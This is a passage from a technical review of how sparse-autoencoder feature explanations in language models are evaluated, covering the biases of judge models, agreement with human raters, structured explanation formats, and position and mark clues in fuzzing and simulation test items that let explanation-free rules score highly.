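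In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with semantic outputs rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Features with semantic inputs were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third. In Gemma, both shares were high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. This difference is likely because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses separate ones. Gemma's shared matrix may also be why VocabProj passed the input test much more often on Gemma's residual stream than on Llama's.

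VocabProj is therefore poorly suited to features in Llama's early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the encoder calculation, but dropped it because it did worse on a small sample spread across all layers. Liu and Deng's result suggests using it for early layers. Averaging over all layers would have hidden its advantage there.

### Other possible reasons for the gap

Steering tests are noisy. Half of the texts in the output test come from pushing a feature below zero, a value that an SAE feature never takes in normal use. In one published example, the explanation was about urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions. All six texts from positive steering mentioned an epidemic, an emergency, a crisis or an invasion, and none of the six from negative steering did. Stronger steering gave similar scores and more repetitive text. This noise moves every method's score towards one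 third and should shrink the differences between methods, so it cannot easily explain why VocabProj overtakes MaxAct in Gemma, an order that human raters also found.

Explanation length might also matter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation gives Gemini more chances to write an activating token, while a shorter one is easier to match with steered text. This fits the comparison between combinations poorly, because three joined explanations should be longer, yet they did better on most output tests and worse on the input tests. A simpler possibility is that the judge can match any of the three parts, whereas Gemini's instructions let it write sentences about only some of them. Length also seems unlikely to explain the difference between MaxAct and VocabProj, because VocabProj's explanations are longer in the published examples, which should help them on the input test.

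Layer depth is a better explanation for some of the evidence. If early features mostly detect words and late ones mostly promote them, input and output scores will be negatively correlated across a whole model, even if they are unrelated within each layer. That could account for much of what Arad and colleagues found. It cannot account for the slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores that Paulo and colleagues reported, because all of those features came from layer 32. However, the two scores were for different explanations of each feature, one written from activating passages and the other from the effects of steering. The correlation therefore does not show that a good input-side explanation tends to be wrong about the output. A difference in depth also cannot explain why MaxAct and VocabProj score differently, since both explained features from the same layers,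 although depth affects the size of the gap.

Finally, some features have no effect that a list of words could describe. On average, only 21% to 26% of features in Liu and Deng's three models had semantic outputs. The share depends on their thresholds. For Gemma 2 2B it was 24%, but 50% with looser thresholds and 10% with stricter ones. To check that the semantic features mattered, they switched off up to 100 per layer and compared each with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same token. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs. This comparison favours the semantic features, because it measures the effect on their own top tokens, at the points where they are most active. But removing them also changed the model's overall predictions far more, with a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for the non-semantic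 features.

Features without semantic outputs can still be important to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to move information between tokens. Liu and Deng identified features whose directions should affect which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it. Switching these features off typically changed the next layer's attention at least nine times as much as switching off matched controls.

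Such features make the output test harder for every method, so they do not explain why one method beats another. But they do make low scores ambiguous, because an accurate explanation could also score low. It would have to describe which tokens attend to which, and a judge that looks for matching words in 25 tokens of steered text could not recognise it as correct.

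## How the judge model affects the score

A detection score of 0.6 can mean that a feature follows no clear pattern, that the explainer described the pattern badly, or that the judge misapplied a good description. The judge's mistakes lower some scores and raise others, so anyone using scores to study features or explanations has to account for those mistakes.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

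Some mistakes are close to random. Let α be the chance that the judge accepts a passage the explanation excludes, and β the chance that it rejects a passage the explanation covers. If exact application of the explanation would give a balanced accuracy of s, the expected score is

expected score = ½ + (1 − α − β) × (s − ½)

Random mistakes therefore pull every score towards 0.5 but, on average, don't change the ranking of explanations. If α and β are both 10%, an explanation that would score 0.80 without mistakes scores 0.74.

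Other mistakes come from how a judge reads. The earlier detection test for the "stop" feature can illustrate this. It had 60 "don't stop" passages, 40 "won't stop" passages and 100 random passages without the word "stop".

| How the judge behaves | "the word 'stop'" | "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the explanation exactly | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gives the wrong answer on a random 10% of passages | 0.90 | 0.74 |
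| Also accepts close variants of what the explanation names | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge in the last row bases its predictions on the explanation's likely intended meaning rather than its literal wording. That meaning matches the feature, so the narrow explanation gets a perfect score and its gap goes unnoticed. Taken literally, the explanation still implies that the feature does not activate on "won't stop". A judge with good general knowledge makes fewer random mistakes, but it may also be better at filling in such gaps.

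### Stronger and weaker judges

Paulo and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the explanations fixed, and separately changed the explainer. They do not name the judge for the second comparison, but it was almost certainly Llama 3.1 70B, because the scores for that model are identical in both comparisons. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Judge | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
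|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A person | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Replacing the judge with Llama 8B lowered all three medians by exactly as much as replacing the explainer with Llama 8B, so a researcher could not tell from the lower scores alone which model was too weak. If its extra mistakes were random, the smaller judge would have kept about 77% of the larger judge's margin over guessing in fuzzing and about 83% in detection.

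Claude and Llama 70B gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Simulation is harder, and a small rate of false alarms lowers the simulation score more. If a feature is active on 5 of 1,000 tokens, and a judge finds all five but also predicts activity on 1% of the others (about ten tokens), the correlation falls from 1.0 to 0.57. In a detection test, wrongly accepting 1% of the non-activating passages would lower the score by only 0.005.

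How strong a judge each method needs affects the choice of method as well as the choice of judge. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the price of fuzzing or detection with Llama to the price of simulation with Claude, since the easier tests do not need the stronger model. They estimate that token-by-token simulation with Claude costs over 300 times as much as fuzzing with Llama.

The last row of the table shows why one test may not be enough to judge an explanation. Explanations written by a person scored no higher than Llama's on fuzzing and detection, but clearly higher on simulation. Although the comparison covered only 100 features, it suggests that the two easier tests missed a real difference in quality, perhaps in how precisely the explanations identified the active tokens.

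### Where judges disagree most

A judge can be reliable on clear cases but unreliable on borderline ones. Puri and colleagues tested this with FADE's three-point ratings of how clearly a passage expresses a concept. They used about 288,000 GPT-4o ratings as the reference and measured how often five other models gave the same rating.

| Judge | Absent (%) | Partly present (%) | Clearly present (%) |
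|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o mini, the standard judge in FADE, gave the same rating to fewer than half of the passages that GPT-4o rated "partly present". FADE discards passages with that rating, so a passage that would be discarded with GPT-4o as the judge can be used as a clear example or counterexample of the concept if GPT-4o mini is the judge.

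GPT-4o rated the concept absent in about 85% of the passages, so even high agreement on this rating leaves many disagreements. GPT-4o mini disagreed on 6.6% of these passages, or some 16,000, which is slightly more than the number both models rated "clearly present". It will have rated some of the 16,000 "partly present", which excludes them from the score. Each one it rated "clearly present" counts as an example of the concept, and if the feature is inactive on it, both responsiveness and purity fall.

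Overall agreement would have hidden this. It is about 88% for GPT-4o mini and 84% for Llama 70B, while a judge that always answered "absent" would reach 85%. The separate columns also show that Llama 70B detected the concept in more of the clear examples, but more often marked a concept as present where GPT-4o marked it absent.

Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably not good enough for the task. Their comparison measures similarity to GPT-4o, not correctness. GPT-4o mini comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so the two may agree partly because they have similar tendencies.

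### When one model family explains and judges

Studies of language models judging other kinds of text suggest further sources of error. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade chatbot replies from 1 to 5, then changed details of the prompt that should not affect the grade. Listing the grade descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's grades, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the numbers with letters changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's grades. Li and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a reply's length can bias a judge and that judges tend to favour their own output.

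Most of these effects are still hypotheses for feature explanations. Reordering the grades could plausibly affect FADE scores, since FADE uses a three-point scale, but detection and fuzzing have no list of grades to reorder. A preference for longer text might help a wordy explanation, but the judge in these tests applies the explanation to passages rather than grading how good it sounds, so biases found in grading tasks may not carry over.

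Self-preference is the more serious worry because so many studies use one model in both roles. Boggust and colleagues, who use GPT-4o mini to write and judge explanations, defend this on the grounds that checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one, and that the judge runs in a separate call without access to the explainer's reasoning. But separate calls to one model still share the same vocabulary and blind spots. If the model tends to write "formal tone" to describe legal text, it may also interpret "formal tone" as legal text when judging, and the explanation will score higher than it would with a different judge.

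To measure this effect, one needs both models in both roles. Suppose that a score is the sum of a contribution from the explainer, a contribution from the judge, and a bonus p when they are the same model. For models A and B, with the explainer named first,

p = ½ × [score(A, A) + score(B, B) − score(A, B) − score(B, A)]

The contributions of the explainers and judges cancel, which leaves only the bonus.

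Delisle and Tan tested Qwen2.5-32B as explainer with Mistral Small as judge, and then the reverse. These are two of the four possible combinations, and they leave out the two in which a model judges its own text. This keeps self-preference out of the scores, but it also means the study didn't measure how large that effect would be. Because the swap changes both the explainer and the judge, a difference in scores can't be attributed to either one alone.

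The results show how much a score can depend on the pair of models. The table gives average AUROC with random negatives, for randomly chosen features and for the 100 features whose removal most damaged the subject model's predictions.

| Subject model and features | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | Mistral explains, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random features | 0.753 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2, most damaging to remove | 0.470 | 0.665 |
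| Gemma 2 9B, random features | 0.833 | 0.777 |
| Gemma 2 9B, most damaging to remove | 0.761 | 0.728 |

For random features, the scores were 0.02 to 0.06 lower in the second arrangement for all eight subject models. With harder negatives, the scores in the two arrangements differed by at most 0.016. So the choice of models mattered more on the easier test, possibly because one judge was better at rejecting unrelated text.

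The large difference in the GPT-2 row affects one of the study's main comparisons. In GPT-2, a single direction carries nearly all the variation in the layer, and many of the most damaging features mainly help rebuild that direction. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs with the direction removed and compared the top features of the two sets. The second set scored 0.257 higher when Qwen explained and Mistral judged, but only 0.049 higher when the models swapped roles. Both gains were statistically significant, so the conclusion that removing the direction helps holds in both setups, but the gain is about five times larger in the first.

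Paulo and colleagues come closer to a full test of self-preference. They report results for Llama 70B judging its own explanations and Claude's, and for Claude judging Llama's, but not for Claude judging its own. Llama scored its own explanations 0.01 higher than Claude's on fuzzing, and 0.01 lower on both detection and simulation. If Llama strongly favored its own wording, the scores would be this close only if Claude's explanations were better by about the same amount. Llama also gave the human explanations higher simulation scores than its own.

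Puri and colleagues found similar evidence in FADE. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, explanations by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B had the same average responsiveness (0.78) and purity (0.70). GPT-4o mini's own explanations scored slightly higher on clarity, at 0.58 compared with 0.54. Clarity requires the judge to write new passages from the explanation, and a model may do this better when the explanation is in its own phrasing. But GPT-4o's explanations scored higher still, at 0.61, so ordinary differences in quality are enough to explain the result. Together, these studies make a large self-preference effect unlikely for these tests, though none was designed to measure it.

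Even a judge's strong preference for its own explanations would matter less when one model writes every explanation in a comparison. In the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the explanations for every method. If it favored its own explanations by a uniform amount, every method's score would have risen equally and their ranking would not have changed.

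Boggust and colleagues checked their choice of model by replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o in both roles, writing explanations and applying them. One pair of methods switched order, although they report that the comparison between methods stayed the same. One kind of English explanation scored 0.01 lower on responsiveness than their structured explanations with GPT-4o mini, but 0.06 higher with GPT-4o. On detection, it went from 0.02 lower to 0.01 higher. Since they changed both roles at once, the improvement could come from GPT-4o writing better English explanations or from it applying them better.

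### What counts as "related to"?

The score depends more on the judge model when the explanation is vague. For example, OpenAI's explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify which other foods count, so that depends on the judge's interpretation.

Suppose a feature is active on passages about pizza and pizza toppings but not on other Italian food. A detection test has 50 passages about pizza, 50 about toppings, 50 about other Italian dishes and 50 about unrelated subjects. Three judges could give the same explanation three different readings:

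| What the judge accepts | Activating passages accepted | Non-activating passages rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pizza | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Pizza and toppings | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |
| All Italian food | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.75 |

None of these judges is wrong, because the explanation permits all three readings. If the negatives were all random, the judge that accepts any Italian food would also score 1.00 despite the vague explanation. Harder negatives expose broad explanations, but they also make the score depend more on how the judge interprets the wording. A good score on such a test may still be partly due to the judge happening to choose the right reading.

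### Explanations in a formal language

Boggust and colleagues try to remove this freedom with semantic regexes, which are explanations written in a formal language. They developed the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element when they found a recurring pattern that the language could not express. Its basic elements are the symbol (an exact string), the lexeme (any form of a word) and the field (anything in a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue").

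An explanation can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, mark an element as optional, or restrict it to a context. For example, the field "color" restricted to the context of politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A feature that responds to times of day followed by "p.m." is written as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

The researchers recruited 24 AI practitioners to test whether people understood these explanations, using 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant read six explanations, three in the structured language and three in English, each of a different feature. For each explanation, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers measured understanding as the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss.

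Participants did as well or better with the structured explanation for 9 of the 12 features. That result is suggestive at best, because if the format made no difference and there were no ties, participants would still do better with the structured explanation on at least nine features about 7% of the time. All 12 features had accurate explanations in both formats, so the study does not cover cases where one format fails.

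The individual answers show more clearly how wording misleads. An English explanation of a feature for the phrase "expected to" added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a sentence that mentioned the phrase without anticipating anything as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another participant read a description of hours "in the 'p.m.' format" as any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", but nobody who saw the structured version left it out.

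Short explanations also caused problems. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences. The structured explanation said only "days of the week", and many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English version mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer, more successful phrases. Structured explanations can still be ambiguous, since the field "musician" could cover names like Taylor Swift, words like "guitarist", or both.

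In automated scoring for the smaller of two Gemma 2 2B SAEs, structured explanations nearly matched the better English method on clarity (0.57 compared with 0.59), but scored lower on detection (0.79 compared with 0.86) and much lower on purity (0.58 compared with 0.77). Some of the gap may come from the judge, which was given only a short description of the structured language and a few examples. Boggust and colleagues saw models misread the language's elements both when writing explanations and when judging them. Some of the explanations may also have been too narrow. A judge trained on the language, or a program that checked the exact strings, would help separate the two causes.

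### Agreement with people

One way to check a judge is to compare its scores with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, using about 700 passages, with at least five per feature. The four ratings, from lowest to highest, were unrelated to the text, vaguely related, incomplete, and descriptive of the tokens' activation. The table compares each feature's average rating with its automated scores. The intervals are approximate and calculated from the number of features.

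| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Fuzzing, simulation and detection scores all agree fairly well with human ratings, and the sample is too small to rank the three methods with confidence. Fuzzing may also have an advantage because the top rating required the explanation to fit the active tokens, which is nearly what a fuzzing judge decides. Raters who had to pick out activating passages from a mixed set might have agreed more with detection.

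Human ratings are also a limited standard of correctness. A person who reads the explanation "the word 'stop'" next to several passages with "don't stop" can reasonably give it the top rating. The rater can't tell that the explanation is too broad without also seeing passages where the feature doesn't activate, such as ones about bus stops. Human and automated scores can therefore agree because neither reflects the error. OpenAI's 2023 check, in which people tended to prefer the explanations with higher simulation scores, may have the same problem if the people saw mostly strong activations.

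Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace a human judge in their output test. Three graduate students took the test for 100 features, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Gemma 2 2B. A statistical procedure then checked, for each student, whether the model agreed with the other two about as well as that student did, with a small allowance in the model's favour. GPT-4o mini passed this check for all three students, with a p-value of 0.03.

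The test shows that the model was an adequate substitute for these annotators, but not that either judged well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that people struggle to spot subtle changes across many short texts, and that the model did better than the students. All the explanations in the test came from VocabProj, so it also gives little evidence of how the model handles explanations of a feature's inputs.

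In a second study, six graduate students rated explanations of 100 Gemma features directly. Their ratings mostly matched the automated results. MaxAct did better than VocabProj for inputs and worse for outputs, and explanations based on all the evidence did best for both. VocabProj's advantage for outputs was smaller than expected, perhaps because the task was difficult. MaxAct may have had an unfair advantage for inputs, since the raters compared its explanations with the same data that the explainer had used.

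*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) replaced the judge model with people on a much larger scale to evaluate explanations of neurons in two image models. Crowd workers marked which images contained the concept named in an explanation, and the researchers compared these labels with the neuron's activations. They tested five explanation methods on 100 random neurons per model, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. With 90 images per pair and two workers per image, the study needed 180,000 labels and cost $720.

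When people did the labelling instead of SigLIP, an image-and-text model, the five methods ranked in much the same order but scored lower. *Beyond Top Activations* tentatively attributes the lower scores to mistakes in the labels. The pattern fits random mistakes, which lower all the scores without changing the order of the methods.

The best method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used SigLIP to build its explanations, so self-preference might have raised its SigLIP score. But it also came first with human labels, so its lead cannot be due only to the shared model. The researchers think it did well because it was designed to explain the whole range of activations, while the other methods focused on the strongest.

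A stable order among five averages is weak evidence that individual scores are accurate. If a judge overrates half of a method's explanations and underrates the other half, the average can be right even though every individual score is wrong. The correlations that Paulo and colleagues found are more relevant to individual scores, but they still allow considerable disagreement about any one feature.

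### Leaving the explanation out

None of these checks can show whether a feature has a pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test can help because it uses no explanation, only four passages that activate the feature and one that does not. Poor or vague wording, or a preference for one model's style, therefore cannot affect the result.

It still depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator sees the pattern in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

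accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 5

The 65% that Paulo and Belrose achieved themselves therefore corresponds to seeing the pattern in about 56% of trials.

The odd-one-out test, used with detection, can help locate the cause of a low score. Suppose a feature has a detection score of 0.55, and the model that judged its explanation also takes the odd-one-out test. The model finds the exception in 84% of trials, which means it recognises the pattern in 80% of them after allowing for lucky guesses. Since this model can recognise what the passages have in common, the fault probably lies in the explanation or in how the judge applied it. A better explainer may solve the problem.

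For the other feature, the model is right in only 24% of trials, hardly better than guessing. The feature may have no recognisable pattern, or the model may be too weak to detect its pattern. Testing people or a stronger model on the same five passages would help to tell which. If they also fail, a better explainer is unlikely to help, at least with passages of that length.

A good result on this test does not mean that a precise explanation exists. If four passages contain "don't stop" and the exception is a random passage, an evaluator can pick out the exception because it lacks the word "stop". If the exception were a passage about a bus stop, the evaluator would need more information about the feature.

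## Scores that can be reached without reading the explanation

Research on natural language inference (NLI) showed that test items can easily contain clues to their own answers. In NLI, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that read only the hypotheses. On SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, it got 69% of the test items right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced such clues to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For example, workers often contradicted a premise by using a word like "nobody" or "never".

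In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen found similar clues in the test sets behind fuzzing and simulation scores. The clues come from the code that builds the test items, which decides where to cut each passage, which tokens to mark and how to order the passages. An explanation-free rule uses only these clues, without reading the explanation or the text. Leakage-adjusted simulatability corrects for explanations that contain the answer, but here the answer is in the test item.

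### One fuzzing item on Neuronpedia

Suppose Neuronpedia runs a fuzzing test on the "stop" feature. To make an activating item, the code takes the 17 tokens centered on the strongest activation, so "stop" is the ninth token. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's highest. If "stop" has an activation of 10 and the next word has 2, the code marks only "stop".

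Non-activating passages have no active tokens to mark, so the code marks random positions instead. The number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up, including weakly active tokens that were not marked. The code resets its random number generator for each passage, so it picks the same positions in every non-activating passage. With two marks, for example, it might always mark the fourth and thirteenth tokens.

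The judge is supposed to rely on the explanation, but it could also answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, or whenever the passage doesn't have exactly two marks. In this example, either rule gives the right answer every time.

Chen tried both rules on 1,001 stored runs, covering 500 random features from one GPT-2 small SAE. The activation peaked on the centre token in 91.3% of the activating passages. The centre rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same items. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 of 500 runs and lost on 59. It beat Llama 3.1 70B on 437 runs and lost on 23. The counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

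Neuronpedia describes the test differently. According to its website, the non-activating passages have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as in the activating ones, and a run uses 100 passages of each kind. The stored GPT-2 runs typically contain 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, so one mistake on a non-activating passage lowers a judge's score by 0.1.

The centre rule's score is uncertain because the stored runs don't record which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong inference would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions were actually random, about a fifth of these passages would have a mark on the centre token, and the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above the judges' average, but the rule would beat them on only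 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant difference. The counting rule is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the positions.

### Different code, different clues

The clue differs between test sets. The table gives a simple rule's balanced accuracy on four sets of fuzzing items. EleutherAI's code, delphi, includes no stored judgements to compare.

| Fuzzing items | What gives the answer away | Rule | Judges |
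|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Activating passages have a mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Non-activating passages have more marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | Non-activating passages always have a mark on the 25th of 32 tokens | 0.978 | – |
| delphi, centred passages | Non-activating passages have a mark on the last token | 0.994 | – |

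The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But non-activating passages have 19.9 marks on average and activating ones 9.2, so counting the marks works very well. This result covers only 12 features and 27 runs. By default, delphi no longer centres its passages, which removes one clue, but it always marks the same token in non-activating passages, which creates another. Chen also noticed that delphi uses the same random seed to pick passages for the explainer and for the test. As a result, the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test passages.

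SAEBench also cuts its passages around the peak, but it uses detection and shows them without marks, so a rule based on marks can't be applied. Other researchers may have copied the problem when they reused the code. For example, Boggust and colleagues followed Neuronpedia's implementation of fuzzing, although they used 50 passages of each kind. Chen did not examine the items from that study.

How well any rule based on marks can do depends on how differently the two kinds of passage are marked. Let p₊(m) be the share of activating passages with the pattern of marks m, and p₋(m) the share of non-activating ones. Then

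balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV), where TV = ½ × Σ |p₊(m) − p₋(m)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if both kinds of passage have the same mix of patterns and 1 if they have no patterns in common. The same bound applies to rules that use only the number of marks. Suppose that 60% of activating passages have one mark, 30% have two and 10% have four, while every non-activating passage has four. TV is then ½ × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.9, so no counting rule can score above 0.95, which is the score from answering "yes" unless there are four marks.

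### Getting the passage right but not the token

Centred passages also reveal the answer in simulation. On Neuronpedia's stored passages, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. OpenAI's simulation data contain a different clue, because the files list each neuron's five top passages before the random ones. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. Over 400 neurons, this rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of them. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this clue.

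The rule never distinguishes one token from another in the same passage. It can still score well because the correlation over all tokens has two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first part covers differences within passages, and r_w is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations after each passage's average is subtracted from both. The second part covers differences between passages, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' average predictions and average activations, weighted by passage length. The symbol η² denotes the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

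If a rule predicts one value for a whole passage, all its variance lies between passages. Then η̂ is 1, the first part disappears, and the score is r_b × η, which can't exceed η. Take ten passages of ten tokens each, with a single active token, at an activation of 1, in each of the first five. The variance over all 100 tokens is 0.0475, and the variance of the passage averages is 0.0025. So

η = √(0.0025 / 0.0475) ≈ 0.23

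Predicting 1 throughout the first five passages gives exactly this score. In OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, the score of the whole-passage oracle that beat GPT-4.

Chen also gave the same 400 explanations to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and 0.010 from differences within them, so Jev was better mainly at identifying which passages activate a neuron and only slightly better at finding the activating tokens within them. When Chen compared the two judges by rank correlation, Jev had no detectable lead.

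### Do judges use the clues?

NLI researchers disagreed about what it means when a test contains a clue. Gururangan and colleagues called SNLI test items "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and "hard" if it got them wrong. The best of three full NLI models got 93.4% of the easy items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues.

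However, the hard items might simply be more difficult. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer. The model they tested gave the new answer at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the other. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

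For fuzzing, the best test of whether judges use the centre clue is the items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The runs for the first 50 features contain only 16 of these for each of three judges. Eleven were activating passages without a mark on the centre token. The judges accepted nine, nine and ten of them, at least as high a rate as for activating passages with a centre mark. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark on the centre token, and every judge rejected all five. These results show no sign that the judges used the centre clue, but 16 items are too few to reveal a weak tendency to use it.

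It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They were more accurate on features where the counting rule worked better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the extra marks, or features that respond sharply to one token may be easier for both the judges and the counting rule. In Paulo and colleagues' format, the judge reads five items in one prompt, so it could notice that some have more marks than others. But a judge that relied on the marks would have scored well even with the wrong explanation, and their randomly assigned explanations scored only 0.51. This is good evidence that their judge didn't rely on the marks in their items, but it doesn't cover Neuronpedia's stored runs.

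The question might be settled with a method that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used on a different kind of judge, models that look for the error in an AI agent's record of its work. The experiment moved one clue in the record and left the error where it was, so any change in the answer had to come from moving the clue. For fuzzing, one could cut the same "don't stop" passage so that "stop" is the fifth token instead of the ninth, and see whether the judge changes its answer.

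A judge trained on such items is more likely to learn the clues. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, the model scored 0.526, and a version trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193 on passages without the position clue. The version without explanations still received the text, so not all of its score came from position. Even so, anyone who trains a judge, as Choi and colleagues did, should check how well it performs without explanations.

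### Removing the clues

To remove the position clue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text. Each of 49 features got about five passages in which it was active, with the peak at a random position, and five random ones. An earlier, simpler attempt joined four stored passages into a longer one. It failed because the peaks were then at the centres of the four pieces, and predicting activity at those four places scored 0.496.

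Language models often rely on a special token at the start of a text. When Chen left it out while recomputing the activations, GPT-2 produced extremely large values at the first real token, and the SAE's activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with those on Neuronpedia. With the token included, the correlation was 0.978.

The table gives average simulation scores on the new passages. For the shuffled scores, the judge received another feature's explanation.

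| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Same position for every feature, chosen to score best | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| Each passage's true average activation | 0.166 |

Both judges clearly used the explanations. Differences within passages contributed 0.285 to Jev's score, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Llama's result is weaker because it did no better than choosing the best position for each feature, though that is a demanding comparison because choosing those positions requires knowing the answers. Jev's result doesn't show that every model of its type can do the task. Two open models that work in a similar way did no better on OpenAI's neurons with the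 correct explanations than with shuffled ones.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule tried on the same items and falls to the level of those rules or below when the explanations are shuffled. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197, below the 0.227 from a rule based on the order of the passages, so it fails the first test. But its score dropped to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled, so it must have been using the explanations. A judge can therefore use the explanations and still get a score that could have been reached without them.

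For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each non-activating passage the same pattern of marks as a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. The two kinds of passage would then have the same mix of patterns, so TV would be 0 on average and any rule based on marks alone would have an expected score of 0.5. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build or test such items. Gururangan and colleagues had made a similar recommendation for NLI, to balance the clues across the answers instead of deleting the easy items. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, would turn "no" into a clue that the answer is something else.

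Copied marks would still leave clues. The mark in an activating passage falls on a word that the feature responds to, while in a non-activating passage it might fall on a comma or on "the". Someone who saw both the marks and the text could often guess which passages were activating without an explanation. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated the general problem with a version of SNLI in which the premise and the hypothesis each contained half of a code for the answer. A model could get every item right by reading both sentences, but could only guess if it read just one.

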